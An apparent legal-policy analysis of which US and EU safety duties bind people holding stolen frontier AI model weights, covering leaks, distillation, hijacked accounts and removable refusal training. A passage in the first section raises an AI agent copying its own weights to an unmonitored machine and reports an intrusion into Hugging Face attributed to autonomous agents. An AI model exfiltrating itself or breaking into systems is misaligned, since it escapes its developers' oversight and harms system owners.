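# Which Safety Obligations Bind People Who Hold Stolen AI Model Weights

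## How people come to hold model weights without permission

The developer of a frontier AI model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its day, has safety duties under statutes, contracts, and its own published policies. Licensed operators, which run the model with the developer's permission and under its terms, also have some duties, partly because they agree to them. Someone who obtained the model without permission has not agreed to any duties, and few writers have asked which ones apply to that person anyway.

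Model weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training, stored in a set of files. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes them as representing the model's knowledge. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights from theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In addition to this money, a rival would need the training data and the algorithmic improvements to produce equivalent weights independently.

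RAND names only two requirements for running a copied model. The first is computing power for inference, the work of producing answers. RAND put its cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), so a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would cost less than five dollars. That estimate dates from 2024, and a larger model may cost more. The second requirement is the architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thinks the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because an engineer can memorize it and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves.

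Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that its author calls hastily written, argues that weights reveal a model's architecture but few of the methods used to train it. A thief would have a working model but little help in building its successor.

### What stays on the developer's servers

A customer of a closed model never receives the weights. The model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the customer sends it requests and gets back answers. The developer can therefore check who is behind an account, run requests and answers through automated filters, and watch for patterns of use that suggest something dangerous. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, an account of the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, mentions automated classifiers, monitoring systems and customer verification. It also reports Anthropic's warning to investors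 that people may get around these safeguards and that verification varies with how a customer reaches the model.

These controls are imperfect, but they do catch people. CBS News reports that Anthropic found accounts using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned them and reported them. Anthropic could do this because the users were on its system. If they had been running their own copy of a model, Anthropic could not have seen their usage and would have had no account to ban.

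None of these controls is part of the weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, "those safeguards are gone". He was talking about lawful downloads, but the same is true of a stolen copy. The holder can run it on private hardware, where the developer cannot suspend it, correct it or see what it is doing. A stolen copy does keep some safety behaviour, because developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the holder can often remove that training.

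So the safeguards that remain depend heavily on what the new holder chooses or is legally required to do. RAND's study lists planning for harm after a theft among the things that matter, but places it outside its scope.

### Who ends up with a copy

An unauthorised holder is anyone who has model weights without permission from the party entitled to give it. The term covers people who otherwise have very little in common.

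The obvious case is an intruder who breaks into a network and copies the files. RAND sorts attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, and treats these as points on a continuum. It includes high-priority operations by nation-states, which it says discussions of commercial companies often leave out. A state agency could therefore realistically hold stolen weights, and any law that relies on domestic enforcement would be hard to enforce against it.

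Broadly, people can obtain model weights without permission by breaking in from outside, misusing access they already have, or combining the two. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports who the company thinks might take its proprietary data: states and groups they sponsor, employees with access, applicants who get hired under a false identity, and staff whom outsiders pressure. Frontier weights can fill terabytes of storage, and RAND expects this to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. RAND also observes that most people who work with a model don't need to read the full weights, so a developer can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying.

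The person who steals model weights may not be the one who runs them. Suppose Developer A trains a model with 3×10²⁶ FLOP and never releases the weights. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and laws usually measure a model's size by the total used in training.) Firm B buys a copy, knowing it was stolen. B then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) with 5×10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixtieth of what A used. Fine-tuning can add abilities or remove safety behaviour. B sells access to the result in the United States and the European Union.

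Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since the original developer has more hardware and can charge less. Banerjee also doubts that the weights would sell for much if free open-weight models are only a few months behind, even though some states might pay $100 million or more. These doubts are reasonable for a thief who competes for A's ordinary customers. They have less force if B sells what A will not, such as a version without refusals, and Banerjee does list misuse of an unguarded model among the motives for theft. Criminals already resell access to models on a black market, as the section on hijacked accounts below describes, so there is some demand for a supplier who does not screen customers.

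Person C finds a leaked copy of A's model online, believes that A published it, and runs it at home. If the weights take up terabytes, C would need an unusual home computer or a compressed copy. The leak might come from a thief who released the model out of conviction, which Banerjee considers possible for activists but unlikely for states, because a state that published stolen weights would face diplomatic consequences. After a few rounds of copying, the people who download the files may not know where they came from. C has the same weights that B bought, but did not steal them or knowingly buy anything stolen.

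A company may also receive weights under a license, install them on its own machines, and still have them after the license expires or the developer terminates it. The company obtained its copy legitimately. Unlike B and C, it also once agreed to terms, which will matter in the discussion of contract obligations.

Finally, Banerjee includes the possibility that the model itself is the thief. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions on computers with some independence, could copy its weights to a machine that its developer does not monitor. The machine's owner would then possess frontier weights without having done anything, and perhaps without knowing. This remains hypothetical, but *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes an intrusion into its servers that an autonomous agent system carried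 out from end to end. CBS News identifies the intruders as OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face said that they had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, so this was not a case of copied weights, but it makes it harder to assume that a person is behind every intrusion.

### The leaks on record

RAND counts at least one case before mid-2024, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites two press reports. The first, from 8 March 2023, concerns Meta's language model LLaMA, which kept circulating despite Meta's takedown notices. The second, from 31 January 2024, says that the chief executive of the French developer Mistral had confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4's performance. That model circulated under the name "miqu".

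As of early December 2026, no developer, government or court has publicly confirmed that a frontier model's weights were stolen or leaked in 2025 or 2026.

Thefts of weights may go unreported, because a thief who wants to use the weights quietly has no reason to announce it and a developer can only confirm what it has detected. The nearest case of the period also shows how a company's first account can change. Fireworks AI, which hosts and runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, found on 6 October 2026 that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the company's first notice stated that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. A month later, a new notice said that for a limited set of accounts the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's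 *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 describes the last item as incomplete model weights.

Fireworks also disclosed a second breach. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that attackers first compromised an outside cloud provider and on 24 October used it to reach Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and none of these reports identifies a frontier model among the files. But the case shows that weights can be exposed at a hosting firm without an attack on the company that trained the model.

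Frontier developers have had intruders and disloyal insiders too. The Indian Express, in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, carries a Reuters investigation that collects several cases:

- In 2023 an outsider took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal chat channels.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee in a case about thousands of pages of confidential AI documents.
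- In July 2026 security researchers got into some of OpenAI's systems, including its main code store.
- In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.
- Later that month a security start-up said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached internal chat channels.

The investigation does not report that anyone took weights in any of these cases. OpenAI says its main code store does not contain them, which, if true, would explain why the July intruders did not take a model.

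That record seems unlikely to last against a determined state. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that puts both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. The Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the claim.

### Distillation and hijacked accounts

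Much of what newspapers call the theft of AI models does not involve taking weights. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A company sends many prompts to a rival's model and trains its own model on the responses. This can copy abilities, but the company ends up with new weights that it trained itself, not the rival's weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model against the terms of service.

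*US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, a Computer Weekly article, quotes accusations that three US developers made in February 2026. Anthropic said that the Chinese firms DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had together created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model and called it a form of intellectual property theft. Computer Weekly adds that all three developers face claims that they took other people's data for training, and that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of these claims.

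The US government backed the developers in September. An advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. It said the six firms had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.AI's share included data from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The advisory calls distillation a legitimate technique but objects to the scale, the evasion and the breach of terms. Some of its detail is imprecise. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the early 2025 date the advisory gives for R1's release. Perhaps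 the agencies mean later versions of R1 and V3.

Criminals also steal companies' login credentials for AI services and resell the access, a practice Google's security researchers call "LLMJacking". Greig reports fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million for some victims. The buyer uses a model without permission, but the weights have not moved, so any filters and monitoring the provider runs still apply, and the provider can cut the account off. Neither distillers nor hijackers hold the original weights, so they are not unauthorised holders in the sense used here.

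### Which duties could reach B and C

A licensed operator of A's model has duties from three sources. Some come from statutes, and others, such as a ban on certain uses, come from the contract with A. The rest come from general law, which binds everybody and includes criminal law and liability for careless harm.

B has no contract with A and did not train the original model, but it modified the model and sells access. C has no contract either, sells nothing, and acted in good faith. Whether a given duty reaches them depends a good deal on how it defines the people it binds. A status-based duty binds only people in a defined role, such as the model's trainer or a licence holder, and may miss both B and C. A weight-based duty binds anyone who holds or uses the weights, however they got them. Which of the licensed operator's duties are weight-based, and which of the others should be?

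## US frontier AI laws: duties on whoever trained the model

US frontier AI laws impose safety duties on whoever trained the model. Person C has trained nothing, so these duties don't apply to C. Firm B has done some training, and whether that makes it a covered developer depends on how a court would read one sentence about computing power. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have applied these laws to anyone holding stolen weights, so the conclusions below about B and C are interpretations of the laws' text.

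### Who counts as a frontier developer

California passed the first of these laws, *California SB 53* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," such a model. The definition does not include owning, holding, copying or running one.

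New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, and both now define a frontier developer in the same way. Under the version that New York's legislature passed in 2025, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient took over its duties. A thief receives no rights, so even that rule would have left the duties with the original developer.

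Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315. As with the other laws, whether it applies to B depends on who must have done the training and whose computing power counts.

Congress has not enacted a frontier safety law. The main proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would cover any "entity" that has trained, or started to train, a model above the same 10²⁶ threshold. The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

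Trahan is now rewriting it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she published an outline of the new version on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will have to be reintroduced in the next one. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

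The FRONTIER bill currently binds nobody. The accord that the heads of several AI companies signed with President Trump in September is not binding either. B never signed it, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

### What a covered developer must do

Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill impose a few basic duties on every frontier developer and many more on larger ones. The most demanding duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

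| Duty | Who owes it under SB 53 | Who would owe it under the FRONTIER bill | Does B owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified model | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | Only if fine-tuning makes B a frontier developer |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer, in its transparency reports | Only if fine-tuning makes B a frontier developer |
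| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Almost certainly not |
| Secure unreleased weights | Large developers, through the framework | Large developers, through the framework | Almost certainly not |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Nobody | Large developers | Almost certainly not |
| Register with the government | Nobody | Large developers | Almost certainly not |
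| Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body | Nobody | Very large developers | Almost certainly not |

Both texts also require frontier developers to report serious incidents, and SB 53 protects certain employees who raise concerns.

None of the duties in the table apply to C. Downloading and running a model is not training, even if it is a compressed copy that somebody else made. C has also not "deployed" the model, because both texts define deployment as making it available to a third party.

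B deploys the model, since it sells access to it. But if B is not a frontier developer, it can deploy it without publishing anything about the model's risks.

Neither text contains a separate duty to keep weights secure. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", and requires the developer to follow that framework. A company that needs no framework therefore has no duty under SB 53 to protect the weights it holds. B could leave A's stolen model on a badly secured server without breaching this law.

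The definition of catastrophic risk has the same limit, because it covers risks from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. If B is not a frontier developer, harm that B causes comes under the definition mainly through the word "storage". The law then deals with the danger from B by regulating A, which may have to consider what could happen if it stores its weights badly and somebody takes them.

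### Has B trained a frontier model?

A's original training and B's fine-tuning total 3.05×10²⁶ FLOP, about three times the legal threshold. B's fine-tuning alone used 5×10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold.

Under the FRONTIER bill, total computing power includes that used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 53 has nearly the same rule.

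This rule arguably covers B. It counts the original training run without specifying who must have carried it out, and the words "the developer applies" seem to qualify only the later modifications. On this reading, B's finished model is a frontier model because the total exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and B trained it because the rule counts fine-tuning as training. This reading also fits the purpose of the laws, because a fine-tuned copy of A's model could be as dangerous as the original, or more so if B has removed its refusals. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

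However, the rule may exist to stop a developer from splitting one model's training into stages that each fall below the threshold. If so, "the developer" is the company that ran the original training, and the rule does not cover outsiders who build on its work. Most people would also say that A trained this model and B modified it.

The broad reading would cover many people besides thieves. Anyone who fine-tuned a large enough open-weight model would become a frontier developer, even a student who spent only a few dollars on the fine-tuning. That is hard to reconcile with the California legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that this might require additional legislation. A court could infer that the current law does not cover such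 companies.

Someone who fine-tunes another company's model may also not know how much computing power went into it, and so could not tell whether the law applied. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider, among other factors, whether people can work out in advance if the law will cover them.

California's definition of a frontier developer also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. B used a twentieth of that amount. Even if the threshold calculation includes the original run, A used that computing power. The federal bill instead refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specifications, which leaves more room to argue that the total used to train the model is what counts.

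The federal wording also mistakenly refers to "subsection (l)" for the specifications, although the definition of a frontier model is paragraph (12). The drafters presumably changed from letters to numbers (l is the twelfth letter), and a court would probably read the reference as paragraph (12).

The narrow reading looks stronger in California, so B probably falls outside SB 53. The two readings are more evenly matched under the federal text, though the broad reading's effect on ordinary fine-tuners would count against it there too.

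Classifying B as a small frontier developer would achieve little in California, because SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large ones. B would have to publish a transparency report with such things as its website, the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. Under the FRONTIER bill, any frontier developer, large or small, that broke the transparency rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation.

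### Why size tests miss a thief

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's amended act uses the same figure. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate this year, also used it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

B might eventually earn $500 million, but a company that sells access to a stolen model has good reasons to stay small and hard to find. The danger from its model also doesn't depend on its revenue, because a single customer could use the unguarded model to make a weapon.

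Under the FRONTIER bill, a developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

The spending test narrows a gap for lawful companies. A high revenue threshold alone would let a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing train frontier models without the heavier duties, though under this bill a laboratory would still need $50 million in revenue for those duties to apply. In a statement, Rep. Obernolte's office praised the link to substantial research and development investment because it spares smaller innovators. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill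 to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The spending test tends to exclude thieves, because avoiding development spending is much of the point of stealing a model. If A's training run cost $2 billion, ten times the figure that RAND cites for Gemini Ultra, B's fine-tuning would cost roughly $33 million at the same price per FLOP. Even if the price of the stolen weights also counted as development spending, adding the $100 million that Banerjee thinks a state might pay would leave B far short of $1 billion.

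Size tests do cover a buyer that is a large AI company and has already trained its own frontier model, because it would be a large frontier developer whatever it did with A's weights. SB 53 requires its framework to apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models". Whether a stolen model is one of "its" models is debatable, but the company would at least have a framework, a regulator and something to lose. A subsidiary's position is less clear, because its parent's revenue counts toward the size test but the subsidiary must first be a frontier developer itself.

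The federal FRONTIER bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature, but SB 53 directs it to aim for a definition covering developers "who are themselves at the frontier", which would not naturally include B.

### Emergency orders and the limits on state law

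Section 8 of the FRONTIER bill does attach to a model's weights. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work with a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover any model made by modifying the original weights. The bill lists fine-tuning, merging with another model and quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. B's version of A's model fits this description.

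But the bill separately lists the people an order binds: the frontier developer, its affiliates, their successors and assigns, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. B took the weights against A's wishes, so it is not acting in concert with A. B is also probably not a successor or assign, since those words normally describe someone who received a business or a right by lawful transfer. An order against A would therefore cover B's model without binding B.

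The Secretary could issue an order directly against B only if B were itself a frontier developer, so the argument about fine-tuning matters here too. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per day, and a willful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

Being a frontier developer might also benefit B. Section 8 would normally entitle it to notice, a chance to fix the problem and an expedited hearing. It would also limit what other parts of the government could do. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes section 8 as the only way for a federal actor to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The text of section 8 is narrower and protects only "a frontier developer's" development, deployment or internal use. If B is not a frontier developer, other agencies keep whatever powers they already have to stop it. They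 could also still act on other grounds, such as theft.

The bill's limits on state law could leave another gap. Section 9 would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. For this purpose it defines a developer much more widely, as an entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model. B trains a model, even if its fine-tuning is too small to make it a frontier developer. So the bill could stop a state from requiring a safety framework from B without requiring one itself. States could still apply their criminal laws and regulate the use of AI systems.

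Trahan's November outline would remove most of this problem. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The other changes that Lau and colleagues describe concern incident reporting and AI systems that help build their successors. None of these changes would alter who counts as a frontier developer.

### What it would take to include B

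SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with fine-tuning more explicitly. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also treated someone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer if that took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Someone who fine-tuned a model below that level did not become a developer, and the result was a "covered model derivative", as was an unmodified copy.

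B's fine-tuning is a sixth of the SB 1047 threshold, so that bill would not have covered B either. But it would have settled the question that SB 53 leaves open, and it would have covered a thief who fine-tuned a stolen model enough to reach the threshold. It also shows that legislators have considered people who build on existing models, and that they based coverage on the amount of fine-tuning, regardless of whether those people had permission to use the model.

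Legislators could cover B by adding these words to the end of the definition of a frontier developer: "or who deploys a frontier model knowing that its developer has not authorized that person to possess its weights". The clause would apply to B whatever its fine-tuning budget. It would not apply to C, who believes the release was genuine and offers the model to nobody, or to people who lawfully fine-tune open-weight models. No legislator, regulator or scholar appears to have publicly proposed such a clause.

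The line would give B only the basic duties. To make B follow a safety framework and secure the weights, lawmakers would also have to waive the size tests for unauthorised holders.

Transparency duties on unauthorised holders would also raise a constitutional difficulty, because a holder's report could amount to a confession. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not convict a man for failing to register an illegal firearm when registering it would have incriminated him. Companies do not have the privilege against self-incrimination, so a reporting duty could be enforceable against Firm B but not against an individual who did the same thing.

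## The EU AI Act: duties on providers, modifiers and users

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on people who supply or use AI as well as on those who develop it, so it covers unauthorised holders more easily than the American laws do. Firm B has several duties as the seller of an AI system. It is uncertain whether B also has the heavier duties imposed on suppliers of powerful models. Person C, who runs the model at home for private purposes, has no duties under the Act.

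The Act has taken effect in stages since February 2025, and a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed parts of it in July 2026. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The guidelines do not discuss who is responsible for a stolen model that somebody else sells, so the conclusions about B and C below come from applying the Act and the guidelines to a case that their drafters may not have considered.

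### What the definitions require

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as A's, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A system is something people can use directly, such as a chatbot. It consists of a model plus other components, such as a user interface (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

Four terms decide most of what follows. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives their official definitions, which come to this:

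- A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. It makes no difference whether the provider charges for it.
- Placing on the market means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time.
- Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free.
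- A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

None of these definitions mentions ownership, a licence or lawful acquisition. The phrase "under its authority" most naturally means that the user controls the system, not that the user has permission to use it. B's location doesn't matter much, because the Act covers providers outside the EU that sell into the EU.

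The Act defines a "downstream provider" as one that builds a system on its own model or on a model that another entity provides "based on contractual relations". B has no contract with A, so it probably cannot demand the documentation that model providers must give to firms building on their models. B still has the duties of a system provider, because those depend on the ordinary definition of a provider.

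### Is B the provider of A's model?

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

More duties apply if the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training A's model took thirty times that. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and the machines that run them. If B were the provider, it would have to protect the stolen weights from being stolen again. California's SB 53 probably does not require B to do this.

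B could not fulfil some of these duties. For example, it has A's weights but not A's training records, so it could not accurately summarize A's training data. The provider's duties would therefore work much like a ban on B selling the model in the EU.

Suppose A has never offered the model to anyone. When B starts selling access, it makes the model available in the EU for the first time, so B places it on the market. But B did not develop the model or have it developed, and A, which did develop it, never placed it on the market. On a literal reading, European customers could be using a model that has no provider.

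The European Commission has a rule for a similar case, in which a developer supplies a model to another firm outside the EU, and that firm builds it into a system and sells the system in the EU. The developer normally counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the other firm becomes the provider instead.

B has a good argument that this rule does not cover it. The rule is written for cases where the developer "makes the model available" to the other firm, and A made nothing available to B. A may also have said nothing about the EU, and may even have been planning a European launch. The rule also concerns firms that build the model into a system, so it may not apply if B sells only raw access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

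The rule's purpose supports the opposite conclusion, since the Commission adopted it "to ensure that all general-purpose AI models used in the Union comply" with the Act. If a developer can avoid responsibility by giving someone a copy and forbidding its use in the EU, a developer that gave nobody a copy should be in at least as strong a position. A developer that keeps its weights secret also refuses distribution everywhere, including in the EU. A could easily strengthen this argument by stating publicly that nobody may distribute or use its unreleased models in the EU.

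The Commission would therefore have good reason to treat B as the provider, but B would have a serious defence in court. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act's definition requires a provider to develop the model or have it developed. In *Könecke* (1984), the Court held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, and B would argue that an analogy with a non-binding guideline is not one.

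### If A already sells the model in the EU

The position changes if A keeps the weights private but sells access to the model in the EU through an API. The European Commission treats this as placing the model on the market, so A is already its provider. B's later sale is not the first placing on the market, and the rule about excluding the EU market does not apply because A chose to enter that market.

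B would not have developed its copy of the weights even if each copy counted separately. The argument for counting copies separately is that EU product law often works this way, and a recital to the Digital Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) refers to "individual units" of the same high-risk system reaching the market at different times. But that recital concerns systems, while the Commission's guidelines treat a model as a single thing throughout its life.

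So B may have fewer duties if it steals a model that A already sells in the EU than if it steals one that A has kept secret. This makes some sense, because a model on sale should already have documentation and a risk assessment. However, A's assessment may depend on account checks and filters that B's copy lacks.

A could also have placed its model on the market without selling access to it. One of the Commission's examples is using a model internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. This example could also apply to an unauthorised holder that uses a stolen model to run its own European business, even if it hides the model from customers.

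### The one-third test for modifiers

Even if B is not the provider of A's model, it may be the provider of its own modified version. Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier is anyone who changes another company's model, is distinct from the original provider and is not acting on its behalf. The description does not require the modifier to have permission.

The European Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A's model took 3×10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. B used 5×10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold, so by this measure B is not a provider.

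If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. B's fine-tuning exceeds that by 50%, so B would be a provider.

The first condition is easy to meet if A has never published the figure. A has no reason to tell B, and the guidelines give a provider's failure to communicate the figure as an example of how the condition is met. It is less clear whether B can estimate the figure, because B can count the model's parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) but may not know how much data A used.

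A common rule of thumb estimates the computing power used in training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Suppose A's model has one trillion parameters and uses all of them for every token. To stay below the one-third threshold, B needs to show only that the original training took at least 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as B's fine-tuning. A's model would reach that after 2.5 trillion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so B could plausibly argue that A used far more than 2.5 trillion.

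This would not meet the guidelines' standard for estimates, which allows an error of up to 30%, but B does not need an exact figure to show that it is far below a third. The lower threshold therefore probably applies to B only if the files reveal very little about the model, or if the Commission insists on an estimate that meets the standard. B can avoid the provider's duties by proving how much it knows about A's training, but that proof may help to show that it knowingly has A's model.

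An earlier version of the test would have covered B more easily. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the preliminary guidelines of April 2025 set a fixed threshold of about 3×10²⁴ FLOP for modifying a model with systemic risk. The final version made the threshold depend on the size of the original model. The Commission reasoned that training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more computing power, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of different models unequally.

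The one-third test is a reasonable measure of how much training someone has done, but it doesn't capture well how much danger they have added, because B could remove A's refusals with far less than a third of the computing power A used. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing refusals significantly changes the model's systemic risk. The Commission's own FAQ would make that argument harder, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they exceed one third.

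In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risk. This test would suit B's case better because it could directly account for the loss of refusals.

If B did qualify as a modifier, it could not claim that its model was small, because the guidelines count the computing power used to train any weights that a developer reuses. A's original training run would therefore count towards B's total. The guidelines also presume that a modified version of a systemic-risk model has systemic risk too, once the modifier qualifies as its provider. The American laws leave this point open. However, the guidelines do not require a company that distilled A's model to count the computing power used to train the original.

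### Duties that come with selling or using a system

B's clearest duties come from the service it sells. B did not develop A's model, but it developed the system built on that model if it added an interface and the other components that customers use. If B offers that system in the EU under its own name, it fits the definition of a provider, even though the model is stolen.

B might instead advertise the service as A's model with the restrictions removed, and argue that it is not selling under its own name. The Act's other categories for this are importers and distributors. An importer is someone in the EU who places on the market a system bearing the name of a company outside the EU, and a distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available. But both definitions cover only AI systems, not bare models, so a seller of raw weights under A's name might fall into none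 of these roles.

The table shows the main duties and when they start. The dates come from the Digital Omnibus and from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation | Anyone who markets or professionally uses a system | 2 February 2025 | Yes | No |
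| Avoid systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Anyone who markets such a system or professionally uses one for this purpose | 2 December 2026 | Yes | No |
| Support staff in understanding AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | Yes | No |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 | Yes | No |
| Mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | Yes | No |
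| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | If it publishes them | No |
| Meet the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 | If the system has such a use | No |
| Meet the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Mainly providers | 2 August 2028 | If the system has such a use | No |

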